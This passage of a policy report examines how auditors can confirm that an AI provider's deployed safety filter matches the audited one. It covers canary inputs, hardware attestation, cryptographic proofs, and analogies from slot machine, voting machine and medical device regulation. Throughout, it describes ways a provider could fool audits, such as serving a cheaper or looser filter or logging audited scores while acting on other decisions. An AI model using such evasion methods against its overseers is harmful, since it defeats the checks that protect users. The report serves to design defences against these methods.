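| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The number of false answers rises about fourfold. Half of that increase comes from doubling the inputs. The rest comes from the assumption that a provider facing a hidden audit would erase its whole gap to be safe, and only this part makes canaries more effective. A provider that accepted a greater risk of failing could falsify fewer answers, so the canaries' advantage may be smaller than the table suggests. In the hate-speech data, the smaller group made up only 8% of the inputs, so a few false answers were enough to change its rate.

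### Canaries for a safety filter

For a filter, the auditor can choose much better canaries than random ones. A dishonest provider has no reason to falsify decisions on inputs that its filter blocks, so all the false answers are among the misses. In the example above, the provider falsifies 940 of 1,200 misses, or 78%. If the auditor has three inputs that are known to get through the live filter, there is about a 99% chance that at least one exposes the provider. If the provider had reported all 10,000 inputs as blocked, a single such input would expose it.

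The auditor first has to find such inputs, which means sending harmful requests to the live service from undeclared accounts. A provider could search its logs for inputs on the agreed list and answer those truthfully. The auditor can prevent this by trying some of the inputs on the live service only after the provider has committed to its decisions. Even then, the provider could make the live service treat everything on the list specially, so the auditor should also try new inputs of the same kind.

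The agreed list has other drawbacks. The provider could train its filter on the 10,000 harmful inputs it receives, and the list would then no longer represent what attackers send. If the filter reads the model's answers, someone also has to produce 10,000 harmful answers and keep them secure. The protocol guarantees only that the decisions stay fixed after the provider commits to them. Showing that the deployed filter made those decisions would take other evidence, such as hardware attestation.

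### Telling a difference from an intent to deceive

All these methods detect differences between what the auditor gets and what users get, but these often have innocent causes. The European Court of Auditors notes that most diesel cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory, and that software like Volkswagen's was only one reason. Critics questioned a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook because the platform's algorithm had changed without notice during the research. The change was a problem for the study whether or not anyone meant to mislead the researchers.

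A difference between the audited filter and the deployed one can be weak evidence of intent. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 providers deceive their auditors, and that a fifth of the other 980, or 196, have a fault that makes the audited filter look better than the deployed one. An auditor who detects every difference will flag 216 providers, but only 20 of them (9%) will be deceivers.

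A difference that favours the provider is only weak evidence that the provider intended it. While Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its human-feedback platforms, outside testers were testing working ones. A company hiding a gap on purpose would have produced the same pattern. Test endpoints also tend to be less busy and better maintained than the public service, so accidental faults will often make the audited version look better.

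Auditors can learn more by asking the provider to explain the difference and then testing the explanation. If the provider blames timeouts at busy hours, the difference should disappear at night. If it blames a faulty update, its records should show the update, and the difference should begin on that date. Californian regulators similarly asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and ran their own tests on the cars. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen's staff gave them data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical problems.

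The proof of intent was that Volkswagen's software recognised the official test schedules, and that managers had discussed this and encouraged their staff to conceal it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* records that the company pleaded guilty in 2017 to three felonies, including conspiracy and obstruction of justice. For a safety filter, comparable evidence would be code that identifies auditors and changes the filter for them, or internal messages explaining why someone wrote that code, neither of which an auditor can see by sending queries alone.

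Users face the same risk whatever the motive, so a regulator shouldn't have to prove intent before ordering a repair. EPA's definition of a defeat device has no motive requirement and covers anything that bypasses or disables a required part of a car's emission controls. A similar rule for filters could prohibit any undisclosed setting that makes the filter weaker for users than for auditors.

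## Can hardware or cryptography prove that the audited filter ran?

Some processors can sign a statement of which program they are running, and the provider can't easily forge it. A provider can also prove cryptographically that the audited classifier gives a certain score for a certain message. Signed statements take little enough computation to cover every message, but the auditor has to trust the hardware maker. Cryptographic proofs don't require that trust, but they take tens of times as much computation as running the filter. Neither method shows that the filter works well or that all traffic passed through it.

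### How a processor vouches for a program

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. Other software on the machine can't read or change what runs there, even if the machine's operator controls that software. Phones use these environments to guard cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". These environments also support remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the program running there so that someone elsewhere can check it.

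*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement. After answering a question, the program requests a record containing the measurement and a hash of the question and answer. The hardware signs this record with a key that the operator can't access.

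The verifier then checks that the signature matches a certificate from the hardware's maker, that the measurement matches that of the audited program, and that the hash matches the question and answer the user saw. Anyone can compute the expected measurement of a public program. If the program is secret, an auditor who has inspected it could publish the measurement.

Jin and colleagues tried to defeat each check by changing a line of the filter's code in ten trials, a byte of the signed record in 100, and the answer in another 100. The checks detected the change in every trial.

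### A public filter around a private agent

Proof-of-Guardrail is meant to let developers of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) show users that a known filter checks the agent's work, while keeping their prompts secret. A public wrapper program contains the filter and its settings. The hardware measures the wrapper, which then loads the private agent and passes everything the agent reads, writes or does through the filter. The developer can change the agent without changing the measurement.

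The researchers tested this on Amazon's cloud with Llama Guard 3 as one of the filters. The protected area increased the filter's check time from about 0.42 to 0.55 seconds and the agent's response time from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. Across all their tests, the slowdown was 25% to 38%. Signing a record added 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 0.005 seconds.

The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the whole filter program and its operating system had to fit in protected memory. The cheaper machine was very small, so this ratio is a poor guide to the cost for large services. Cai and colleagues measured a model with 8 billion parameters, the size of Llama Guard 3, on an NVIDIA H100 processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected mode reduced tokens per second by only 3%, although the first token took 16% longer to arrive.

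Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, so a harmful answer can come with a valid record. A malicious developer can also study the public filter and design an agent that gets past it. If the wrapper has a flaw that lets the agent run its own commands, the agent could bypass the filter without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts from the developer, not executable code.

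### Checking an agent against regulations

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses the same kind of hardware to test agents before release, and regulators can check the results without seeing the model's weights. For each task, a planning model lists the agent's expected actions, the operating-system functions the agent may use, and the regulations that apply. A monitor compares everything the agent does with this list and blocks anything that doesn't match.

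Some of these comparisons are exact, such as whether the agent called the expected tool with the expected inputs, and these had no errors in the tests. Legal questions need judgment, so KNOX uses a language model to assess them under the EU's data protection law (GDPR) or the US health privacy law (HIPAA). For example, a hospital's agent may be allowed to send a patient's results to an insurer for payment but not to a marketing company.

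The judge blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the three agents tested, but only 81.8% of those by the third. It also blocked 4% to 10% of lawful disclosures. Attestation can prove that this judge examined a disclosure, but an auditor still has to measure how often the judge is wrong.

KNOX also makes signing faster. The program creates its own signing key inside the protected area, and the hardware certifies that key. Each later signature takes about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with about 4 milliseconds for a signature from the hardware. In total, KNOX added less than 1% to the running time, excluding the overhead of the protected area itself. A filter that makes many decisions could use the same technique to sign each one.

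### What the measurement has to include

A hardware measurement does not cover a filter that runs elsewhere. In the Proof-of-Guardrail tests, Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside service, and the wrapper sent messages to it over the internet. The measurement therefore covered the code that called the filter but not the filter's weights. If the outside service had switched to a compressed copy, every record would still have passed verification. Jin and colleagues let the verifier decide whether to trust such services.

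Thresholds can go unmeasured in a similar way. If the program loads its threshold from a central store after it has started, an engineer can raise the threshold without changing the measurement. KNOX has a similar gap because it sets new limits on operating-system functions for each task, but the hardware measures the system at launch. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware's signature alone can't show that those limits were in force. They propose adding the limits to the measurement. A filter provider could do the same with its thresholds, or include the current threshold in each signed record.

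The record must also cover the right data. In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, Proof-of-Guardrail's records included the answer but not the question, so a user could confirm that the filter had checked the answer, but not which question the agent had been answering.

Even a complete measurement covers only the answers that come with a record. The contractors on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms would have received answers without one and probably wouldn't have noticed. A provider could prevent this by storing the model's weights encrypted and releasing the key only to machines that attest that they are running the audited filter. An engineer who connected a new product without the filter would then get no answers, unless someone had kept an unencrypted copy of the weights.

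Every legitimate update also changes the measurement, so verifiers need a current list of approved measurements. A related system, Attestable Audits, shows users that the model they are talking to has passed a security audit. Jin and colleagues consider their own approach more flexible, because a developer can adopt a filter that others have already tested instead of repeating a full audit. If the provider retrains the filter every month, someone still has to test each new version.

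### Who vouches for the hardware

With attestation, an auditor trusts the hardware's maker instead of the filter's provider. In the Proof-of-Guardrail tests, that maker was Amazon, which runs the protected areas and signs the records. Attestation is much less convincing if the AI company is also the cloud company, because it would be vouching for itself.

Duddu and colleagues also assume that nobody physically tampers with the machine. They note that researchers have recently used physical attacks on computer memory to extract secrets from protected areas. A provider that owns its data centres has the physical access these attacks require. Renting machines from an independent cloud company would reduce this risk. Less invasive attacks, which infer secrets from how long a program's operations take, also remain possible.

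Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation ties a service to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, both AI processors. A company that runs its filters on these would have to move them to other hardware before it could use attestation.

### Proving a computation with mathematics

A cryptographic proof lets someone check a long computation without repeating it. Suppose a provider claims to have multiplied two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, *A* and *B*, and gives the result as *C*. Redoing this in the usual way takes a billion small multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column *r* of 1,000 numbers and check that *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*, which takes three million. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime *p* (keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*), a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. For a prime near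 two billion, like the one in the system described below, that is about one in two billion.

Proof systems extend this idea to a whole classifier and to verifiers who don't have its weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights as a hash does. For each message, the provider commits to the intermediate numbers in the computation and answers random challenges about them. For steps such as rounding, it shows that each result appears in a fixed table. A zero-knowledge proof also masks these numbers, so the verifier learns nothing about the weights except that they gave the stated result.

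An auditor could record the commitment during the audit. Any later proof that matches it would show the decision the audited weights produce for a message.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system that lets a provider commit to a model and prove that a response came from it. Anthropic and its collaborators tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving takes about 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model. A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 to 21 seconds.

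FlashProve's reference implementation has two verifiers. Its developers proved in Lean that the slow one accepts only valid statements, and the fast one gave the same result on every test proof. But Anthropic doesn't guarantee that its paper, Lean protocol and running code match, so people have to compare them.

### How long a proof takes

Proofs have become much faster. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), an early system took 88.3 seconds to prove one decision by VGG-16, an image classifier, and a later one took 2.2 seconds.

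Safety filters for text are often larger. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, on ordinary processors. The medium size has about 355 million parameters, close to the 435 million in HarmAug's distilled guard. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) timed the main operations of models with one to two billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) generated proofs for a model with 32 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports how long FlashProve takes to prove one token after a long prompt.

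| Model | Input, in tokens | Time to prove | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16 | 104 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| GPT-2 Medium | 16 | 222 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| GPT-2 Large | 16 | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters | 512 | 41 to 59 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | Solberg |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 | 58.8 seconds | *Maverick* |

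The smallest models took the longest here, so the proof software and hardware matter more than model size. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token across published systems.

Solberg's proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. If time and cost grew in proportion to the model's size, a guard with 8 billion parameters would need about 23 seconds and 1.6 cents for the same input. That would be too slow to finish before each answer, and proving a million messages of that length a day would cost about $16,000. Proving a few hundred of them for an auditor would cost only a few dollars.

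A proof also has to cover less for a filter than for a chatbot. By default, FlashProve checks only one token of a response, which Solberg counts as a limitation. But Llama Guard 3 begins its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", so an auditor may need to check only one token for a guard of this kind. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens would be a bigger problem, because many conversations are longer.

### Which version the proof describes

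FlashProve and Sable avoid rounding that varies between runs by proving an integer version of the model, in which every step has a fixed result. Converting the model to integers also changes it. Solberg found that the integer and usual versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions in Wikipedia text. On two Qwen3 models, scores on a broad knowledge test fell by at most 1.6 percentage points.

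If the provider audits the usual version and produces proofs for the integer one, the auditor has to measure how often the two versions disagree. The provider could avoid this by using the integer version for both the audit and live traffic. Sable's serving software gives the same result for a message whatever else the server is processing. On one graphics processor with 32 simultaneous requests, it generated text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version.

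Song objects that providers don't run an integer copy, and that an honest provider can't produce a proof when the copy and the model it does run give different answers. FlashProve-Next instead checks random parts of the computation the provider normally runs, and allows for rounding. At its default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model. They suit a filter less well, because changing only its last layer could reverse a decision while leaving nearly all the computation correct. Lowering the share that a provider could skip from a half to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. The first version of FlashProve-Next also leaves out external classifiers, although Song notes that a provider could cover one by committing to it as a separate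 model.

### Choosing which decisions to prove

Attestation identifies the program that ran, while a cryptographic proof shows only that the committed weights give a certain result, which the provider can compute afterwards. A provider could therefore replace the audited filter on live traffic with one that costs less to run, and still produce a valid proof for every message on which the two filters agree.

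Suppose the two filters disagree on 5% of harmful messages and on no harmless ones, and one message in 1,000 is harmful. They then disagree on one message in 20,000. If an auditor picks 300 messages at random and asks for proof of each decision, the chance of finding a disagreement is only 1.5%.

The provider can make this test far stronger by recording the exact score of every message and giving the auditor a hash of the log each day. The cheaper filter would give slightly different scores on most messages, even when its decisions were the same, and the provider couldn't prove those scores with the audited weights. If 1% of the scores in the log came from another filter, an auditor who requested proofs for 300 randomly chosen scores would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. On the estimate above, the 300 proofs would cost about $5 and take one graphics processor two hours.

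A provider could still log the audited filter's scores while acting on another filter's decisions. Running both filters would save no money, but it could let the provider allow more messages through. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare the log with what users received.

### Choosing between hardware and proofs

| | Hardware attestation | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost | 3% to 15% fewer tokens per second on an H100 | About 41 to 94 times the cost of running the model |
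| Time to produce | A tenth of a second or less | Usually a minute or more |
| Secrecy of the weights | Protected unless someone breaks into the hardware | FlashProve hides them; Sable doesn't |
| What the verifier has to trust | The hardware's maker, and that nobody tampered with the machine | The mathematics and the verifier's software |
| What it shows | Which program ran | What the committed weights decide |

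Keeping weights secret matters more for a filter than for many other models, because attackers could search the weights for ways to get past it. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights completely. Sable therefore suits filters whose weights are already public, or auditors who already have them. Proof-of-Guardrail, in its published form, also needs a public filter.

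Protected processors are already in everyday commercial use, and NVIDIA has built the feature into Hopper and Blackwell, the two latest generations of its AI chips that Cai and colleagues discuss. The systems that apply this hardware to filters and regulatory checks are at an earlier stage. Proof-of-Guardrail has public code and a working demonstration, and KNOX is a research prototype. FlashProve is also a prototype. On its page for the *AViD Workshop 2026*, the research organisation FAR.AI describes real-time proofs of leading models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. For now, a provider could rent hardware to attest its filter's decision on every message, and produce cryptographic proofs only for the messages an auditor selects.

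## Do other regulated industries require the tested and running versions to match?

Regulators in other industries have dealt with changing software for decades, mostly with simpler tools than attestation or cryptographic proofs. For slot machines, voting machines and encryption software, an approval covers only the exact version that a laboratory tested. For AI medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for future changes together with the device. For US companies' accounting software, an auditor can keep relying on an old test if the software hasn't changed and the company controls changes well. Safety filters are harder to regulate this way because a provider may need to change one within hours of a new attack.

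### Slot machines

Nevada is strictest about the part of a slot machine that decides who wins, which the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) calls the control program. The control program includes the random number generator and the code that pays winning bets, but not artwork or sound unless players need them to understand the game. Only a licensed manufacturer may change a control program, and the Board's chair must first approve the change in writing.

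Gaming machines do most of the checking themselves. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) requires a machine to use hashes to confirm that its programs and data are authentic copies of the approved ones. The machine must do this every time someone switches it on, resets the game or opens its door. If the check fails, nobody can play the machine until staff intervene. When games run from a central server, the server must check its own programs at least once every 24 hours and keep the results for 90 days.

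The machine must also produce hashes on demand, including a kind called HMAC that mixes a key into the calculation. If an inspector chooses a new key for each visit, a machine can't pass by repeating a stored hash. A machine running a different program could still pass by hashing an unused copy of the approved one. The standards separately require machines to search their rewritable storage for programs that shouldn't be there, and to stop if they find any.

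Some of these rules would work well for filters. If a machine's game runs on a server, play must stop when the machine loses contact with the server. A filter provider could likewise withhold the model's answers whenever the classifier fails to respond. A machine in diagnostic or demonstration mode must show this continuously on its main screen, whereas Volkswagen's cars hid their test mode.

For games that involve skill, matching hashes can't show how much a machine will pay out, because that depends partly on the players. Nevada therefore checks the results too. Every 10,000 games, the machine compares the share of bets it has paid back with the share predicted by its design. If they differ by more than 4 percentage points three times in a row, the machine stops. A safety filter is similar to a game of skill, because its miss rate can rise as attackers improve even if the filter stays the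 same. But a slot machine can count what it has paid, while a filter has no record of which allowed messages were harmful.

State inspectors visit every licensed location at least once every three years, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Board Informational Report* (2026). The division responsible has 15 engineers, auditors and technicians, who also review about 2,000 new and modified products a year. Nevada had 149,367 slot machines in June 2025, about 10,000 per staff member, so the state relies heavily on the checks that the machines run on themselves.

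Anyone in Nevada who operates an unapproved or significantly modified gambling machine can face disciplinary action under *Nevada Revised Statutes 463.305*. The chair of the state's Gaming Control Board can revoke the approval of a machine that doesn't work as approved, and the revocation stays in force during an appeal. A manufacturer that learns that an approved machine no longer meets the standards must tell the Board within three business days.

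Casinos sometimes run the wrong software despite such rules. The Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario reviewed 40 instances of revoked or unapproved software in bill validators, the parts of gaming machines that check banknotes. They occurred at four casinos in February and March 2025. The regulator ordered the operator, Great Canadian Entertainment, to pay C$120,000, or C$3,000 per instance.

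Revoked software can still match an approved hash if the inspector's list is out of date. The same could happen with a safety filter if an engineer restored an old audited release after testers had found a serious weakness in it. Auditors therefore need to be able to withdraw approval from a release, and the provider's servers need to check the current list of approved releases.

A match also means little if the original test was poor. In 2018 Nevada fined a private test laboratory, Gaming Laboratories International. Roedel (2018) reports that, according to the complaint, the laboratory failed to evaluate a casino revenue system independently, helped the developer improve it, and then certified that it had passed. AISI's reports also helped OpenAI improve its filters, which was the purpose of that work. But if testers help repair a filter and are then asked to certify it, someone else should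 probably check the repaired version.

### Voting machines

Congress created the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) in 2002 and made it responsible for certifying voting systems, as the EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual* (2026) explains. Manufacturers take part in the certification programme voluntarily. The programme's aims include supporting state certification and helping local officials check machines on delivery and before elections, according to the EAC's *Testing and Certification Program Manual*.

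Testing a voting system's source code doesn't show that the manufacturer will install a program made from that code. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) addresses this with a "trusted build", in which the test laboratory makes the installable program itself. The EAC's archived page *How Does a Voting System Get Certified by the EAC?* places this step between approval of the test report and certification. The laboratory then gives the EAC the source code, the files' signatures (fingerprints for identifying them), the finished program and a detailed description of how it built the program, according to *Election Code Voting Systems* (2023).

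Election officials can compare the software on their machines with the certified build. According to the archived page, the manufacturer supplies the tools for this, so officials who use them have to trust the company they are checking. An independent tool would be better, and its makers could use the files held by the EAC as a reference. A check before an election also can't detect changes made afterwards.

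The EAC can decertify a system over a mismatch, but the federal programme is voluntary, so state rules largely determine which machines a county may use. The EAC handles smaller changes, such as security patches or replacements for discontinued hardware, through a separate process called an engineering change order.

A trusted build could solve the problem of compressed filters. The auditor would compress the classifier, test the compressed version and record its hash, and the provider would deploy that exact file. The audit would then describe the classifier that users encounter, so nobody would have to estimate how often the compressed and uncompressed versions give different results. The auditor would still need to check the thresholds and routing around the classifier.

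### Encryption software

NIST and its Canadian partner test individual cryptographic algorithms and validate complete modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles the keys. The current standard for modules is FIPS 140-3. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and the certificate names the vendor, the version and the operating environment used in the test. Users can compare these details with the module they are running.

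When a vendor patches a validated cryptographic module, the validation still covers only the old version, according to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016). Suppose version 2.1 has a certificate, and researchers publish a way to steal keys from it. Version 2.2 fixes the flaw but has no certificate. An organisation that insisted on validated software would have to keep using version 2.1, despite its known flaw.

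NIST strongly recommends patching anyway. On this page, which it last updated on 4 December 2026, it advises vendors to have a laboratory test the patched version quickly, and offers a faster review for fixes to published vulnerabilities. It leaves each organisation to decide when to patch, because it has neither the information nor the authority to decide for them.

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024) lists 11 kinds of submission, including separate ones for new operating environments, changes that don't affect security, and published vulnerabilities. Thales' *Reconciling Vulnerability Responses Within FIPS 140 Security Certifications* (2018) describes how vendors, test laboratories and NIST worked together on a quicker route for vulnerability fixes. Under the previous standard, NIST waived its fee for these fixes to encourage vendors to patch, according to atsec's *Zen or the Art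 of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*. The laboratory ran regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work. A vendor that changed more than 30% of a module's security-relevant content needed the equivalent of a new validation.

A percentage limit like this would work badly for a safety filter. Retraining can change nearly every weight but few decisions, while raising one threshold can more than double the miss rate. A regulator would do better to specify how decisions might change, and in which direction.

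### AI medical devices

Developers of AI medical devices often want to retrain them on new data. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its application to sell a device. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the manufacturer then doesn't need a new marketing application for each change the plan covers.

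Under the 2024 text of the guidance, reproduced by Innolitics, a manufacturer should use the plan to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their likely effects. FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from more hospitals, followed by a test on 500 scans of strokes and 500 healthy scans, none of them used for training. The company may release the new version without another application if it detects at least 450 of the strokes and raises false alarms on at most 50 of the healthy scans. The plan doesn't cover extending the software to look for tumours, however well the new version performs.

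The plan also needs to limit how many times the company can try. A version that detects only 88% of strokes has about a 10% chance of reaching 450 out of 500 by luck. If the company tested five such versions, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%.

A provider could write a similar plan for its filter without knowing what the next attack will be. The plan might let engineers retrain the classifier on any newly discovered attack. Before releasing the new version, they would have to show that it blocks rewordings of that attack and performs at least as well as the audited version on other harmful inputs, which an auditor could keep private.

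However, unlike strokes, attacks on filters change to avoid detection. A set of scans can remain a good test for years unless patients or scanners change, but a set of known attacks may soon be a poor guide to what attackers are trying. A plan for a filter would therefore need regular red-teaming as well as a fixed test. Under FDA's approach, the manufacturer also tests each change itself, so an auditor would want to inspect the results, including those for versions that failed.

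### Software in company accounts

Auditors of listed US companies have to assess the companies' internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors in the accounts. Under one common control, a company pays a supplier's invoice only if it matches the purchase order and the record of goods received, within set tolerances. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) describes how to test this in SAP, a widely used business program. The auditor reviews the tolerances and then simulates transactions, including one that falls outside them. With a tolerance of 2%, for example, the software should pay an invoice for $1,010 on a $1,000 order, but not one for $1,050.

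Software of this kind normally does the same thing every time, so the auditor may not have to repeat the test the next year. The rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates these auditors. It calls the approach benchmarking and the last full test the baseline. The auditor can rely on the baseline under two conditions:

- The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective, and someone continues to test them.
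- The auditor verifies that the control hasn't changed since the baseline.

Benchmarking is most suitable when the auditor can match the control to a particular program, the program rarely changes, and a reliable report shows when the company last compiled each program in use. It can work especially well for purchased software that the customer can't modify.

The standard also warns that a control may depend on tables and settings outside the program, such as the table of rates used to calculate interest. In the invoice example, raising the tolerance from 2% to 20% would let the software pay an invoice for $1,150 without changing the program's compilation date. Changing a filter's threshold could similarly change what it blocks without changing its program.

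After some time the auditor has to establish a new baseline even if nothing has changed. The standard sets no fixed period, so the auditor considers how good the company's computer controls are, whether related programs have changed, when other relevant tests took place, and how serious an error would be. Changes in the business also matter, because a control designed for a file of positive amounts may stop working when negative amounts appear. A text filter could similarly fail if the provider began letting users upload images.

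If the control has changed, the old test no longer supports a conclusion about it, and the auditor needs new evidence. If restrictions on the audit prevent the necessary work, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. The auditor also can't assume that a control works because no errors have been found. This rule would have helped at Anthropic, where nobody complained about the missing filters on the human-feedback platforms.

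Benchmarking is a poor fit for a classifier that is frequently retrained, but it could work for the code that routes messages to the classifier, because that code follows exact rules and may change much less often. The auditor would test the routing once, then check every few months that the code and its settings had not changed and that the provider still controlled who could alter them. An auditor who discovered Anthropic's misapplied flag would have had good reason to stop relying on earlier tests of the routing.

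### How the schemes compare

| | Who checks | What they compare | How often | What happens on a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines in Nevada | The machine and state inspectors | Installed programs with approved ones | At every start; inspectors visit at least every three years | The machine stops, and the operator may face discipline |
| US voting machines | Local officials, with federal and state support | Installed software with the trusted build | On delivery and before elections | Depends on the state; the EAC can decertify the system |
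| Encryption modules | A laboratory and NIST's programme; users check their own copies | Version and operating environment with the certificate | When the vendor submits a new version or a user checks | The new version has no validation until it passes its own review |
| AI medical devices | FDA reviews the plan; the manufacturer tests each change | The change and its test results with the plan | At each change | The plan doesn't authorise the release |
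| Automated accounting controls | The company's outside auditor | The program and settings with the baseline | Usually at each annual audit | The auditor needs new evidence |

Slot machines are the only case here in which a failed check automatically stops the system. This is practical because a casino can switch off one machine and leave the rest running. Similarly, an AI provider could take a server with the wrong filter out of use and send its traffic to others, since shutting down the entire service would be excessive.

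### Repairing a filter before anyone approves the repair

Requiring an exact match can leave users with a filter that has a known flaw. Suppose a new attack gets 100 harmful answers a day past a filter, and engineers can fix it in four hours. About 17 harmful answers get through if the fix is deployed as soon as it is ready, compared with about 9,000 if approval takes 90 days. Nevada's regulators set themselves a 90-day limit for testing or inspecting a new gaming device, according to Vixio's *Nevada Issues New Guidelines For Gaming Technology Approvals*.

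The best argument for letting providers update freely is that attackers keep searching for weaknesses and can share what they find, so an unchanged filter may protect users less each month even though every hash still matches the audited version. A provider that had to wait for approval might also become reluctant to look for faults, because finding one would leave it with a known weakness it wasn't yet allowed to fix.

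The best argument for requiring an exact match is that the requirement doesn't depend on the provider's judgment about which changes matter. Engineers fixing an urgent fault have little time to test for side effects, and a provider could describe a looser filter as a repair. If the filter changes every week and an audit takes six weeks, users may be relying on a report about a version that is already six updates out of date.

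A rushed repair can also do harm. It might block the new attack but raise the miss rate on other harmful requests from 5% to 7%. With 1,000 such requests a day, 20 more would get through daily, or 300 if a retest found the fault after 15 days. That is still far fewer than 9,000. But if the original attack produced only two harmful answers a day, waiting 90 days would let through 180, and the rushed repair would be worse. Counting answers also treats them all as equally harmful, although one useful answer about a biological weapon could matter more than thousands about minor fraud.

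Even Nevada makes exceptions for emergencies. The chair can approve a change orally if it is necessary to prevent cheating or a malfunction, and the manufacturer must then apply in writing within 15 days. The regulator still makes the decision. To do the same for AI filters, a regulator would have to be available at all hours.

NIST's policy seems a better model for urgent repairs, because it treats running a new version and claiming that it has passed a test as separate matters. A filter provider could deploy a fix immediately but would have to stop advertising that the old audit covers its current filter. Customers would know that the new version was untested, and the provider would have a commercial reason to get it tested soon.

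The policy works only if retests can keep up with changes. If a provider updates its filter every week and a retest takes a month, each version is replaced before its retest ends, and the provider never has a validated filter running. It could avoid this by leaving the audited filter in place and putting urgent fixes in a second filter, which could block more content but not allow anything the first one blocked. The audited miss rate would then remain an upper limit for the same inputs. Every few months, engineers could combine the fixes into a new release and send it for a full audit.

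This arrangement costs more to run and will usually raise more false alarms. It also can't help when the urgent problem is that the filter blocks too much, for example if an update stops hospital staff from getting information about poisons. The rules therefore need to depend on the type of change.

| Change to the filter | A reasonable rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lower a threshold or add a second blocking filter | Deploy at once and tell the auditor | Nothing that the filter used to block gets through |
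| Retrain the classifier on a new attack | Deploy under a plan approved in advance, then retest | The new version may miss older attacks |
| Raise a threshold or exempt a customer | Get approval first, with a short emergency exception | More harmful messages may get through |
| Keep the same routing code and settings | Rely on the old test while change controls work | The rules are exact, and the auditor can confirm that they haven't changed |

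Emergency changes also need an expiry date. Otherwise, an exemption an engineer grants for one night can stay in place for months because nobody has a reason to look at it again. If the system removed each emergency exemption after 15 days unless the auditor had approved it, the stricter filter would return even if everyone forgot about the exemption.

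## What do AI laws and audit standards require after a filter changes?

Most AI laws regulate models or particular products, so a provider can often change its filter without a new test. The main exception is the EU's code of practice for the most capable models. Signatories must reassess a deliberate change before release if it seriously weakens their argument that the model is safe enough. But the code is voluntary, and the provider is the first to judge how serious a change is. Researchers have proposed stricter standards, under which an audit finding would lapse when the filter changes.

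The examples below use the earlier hypothetical, in which the miss rate rises from 5% to 12% when the provider raises the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act's most detailed rules about changes apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or forms part of a medical device. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as risk management, accuracy and robustness. For most uses outside regulated products, the provider does this assessment itself.

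The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented, much as the FDA does for medical devices.

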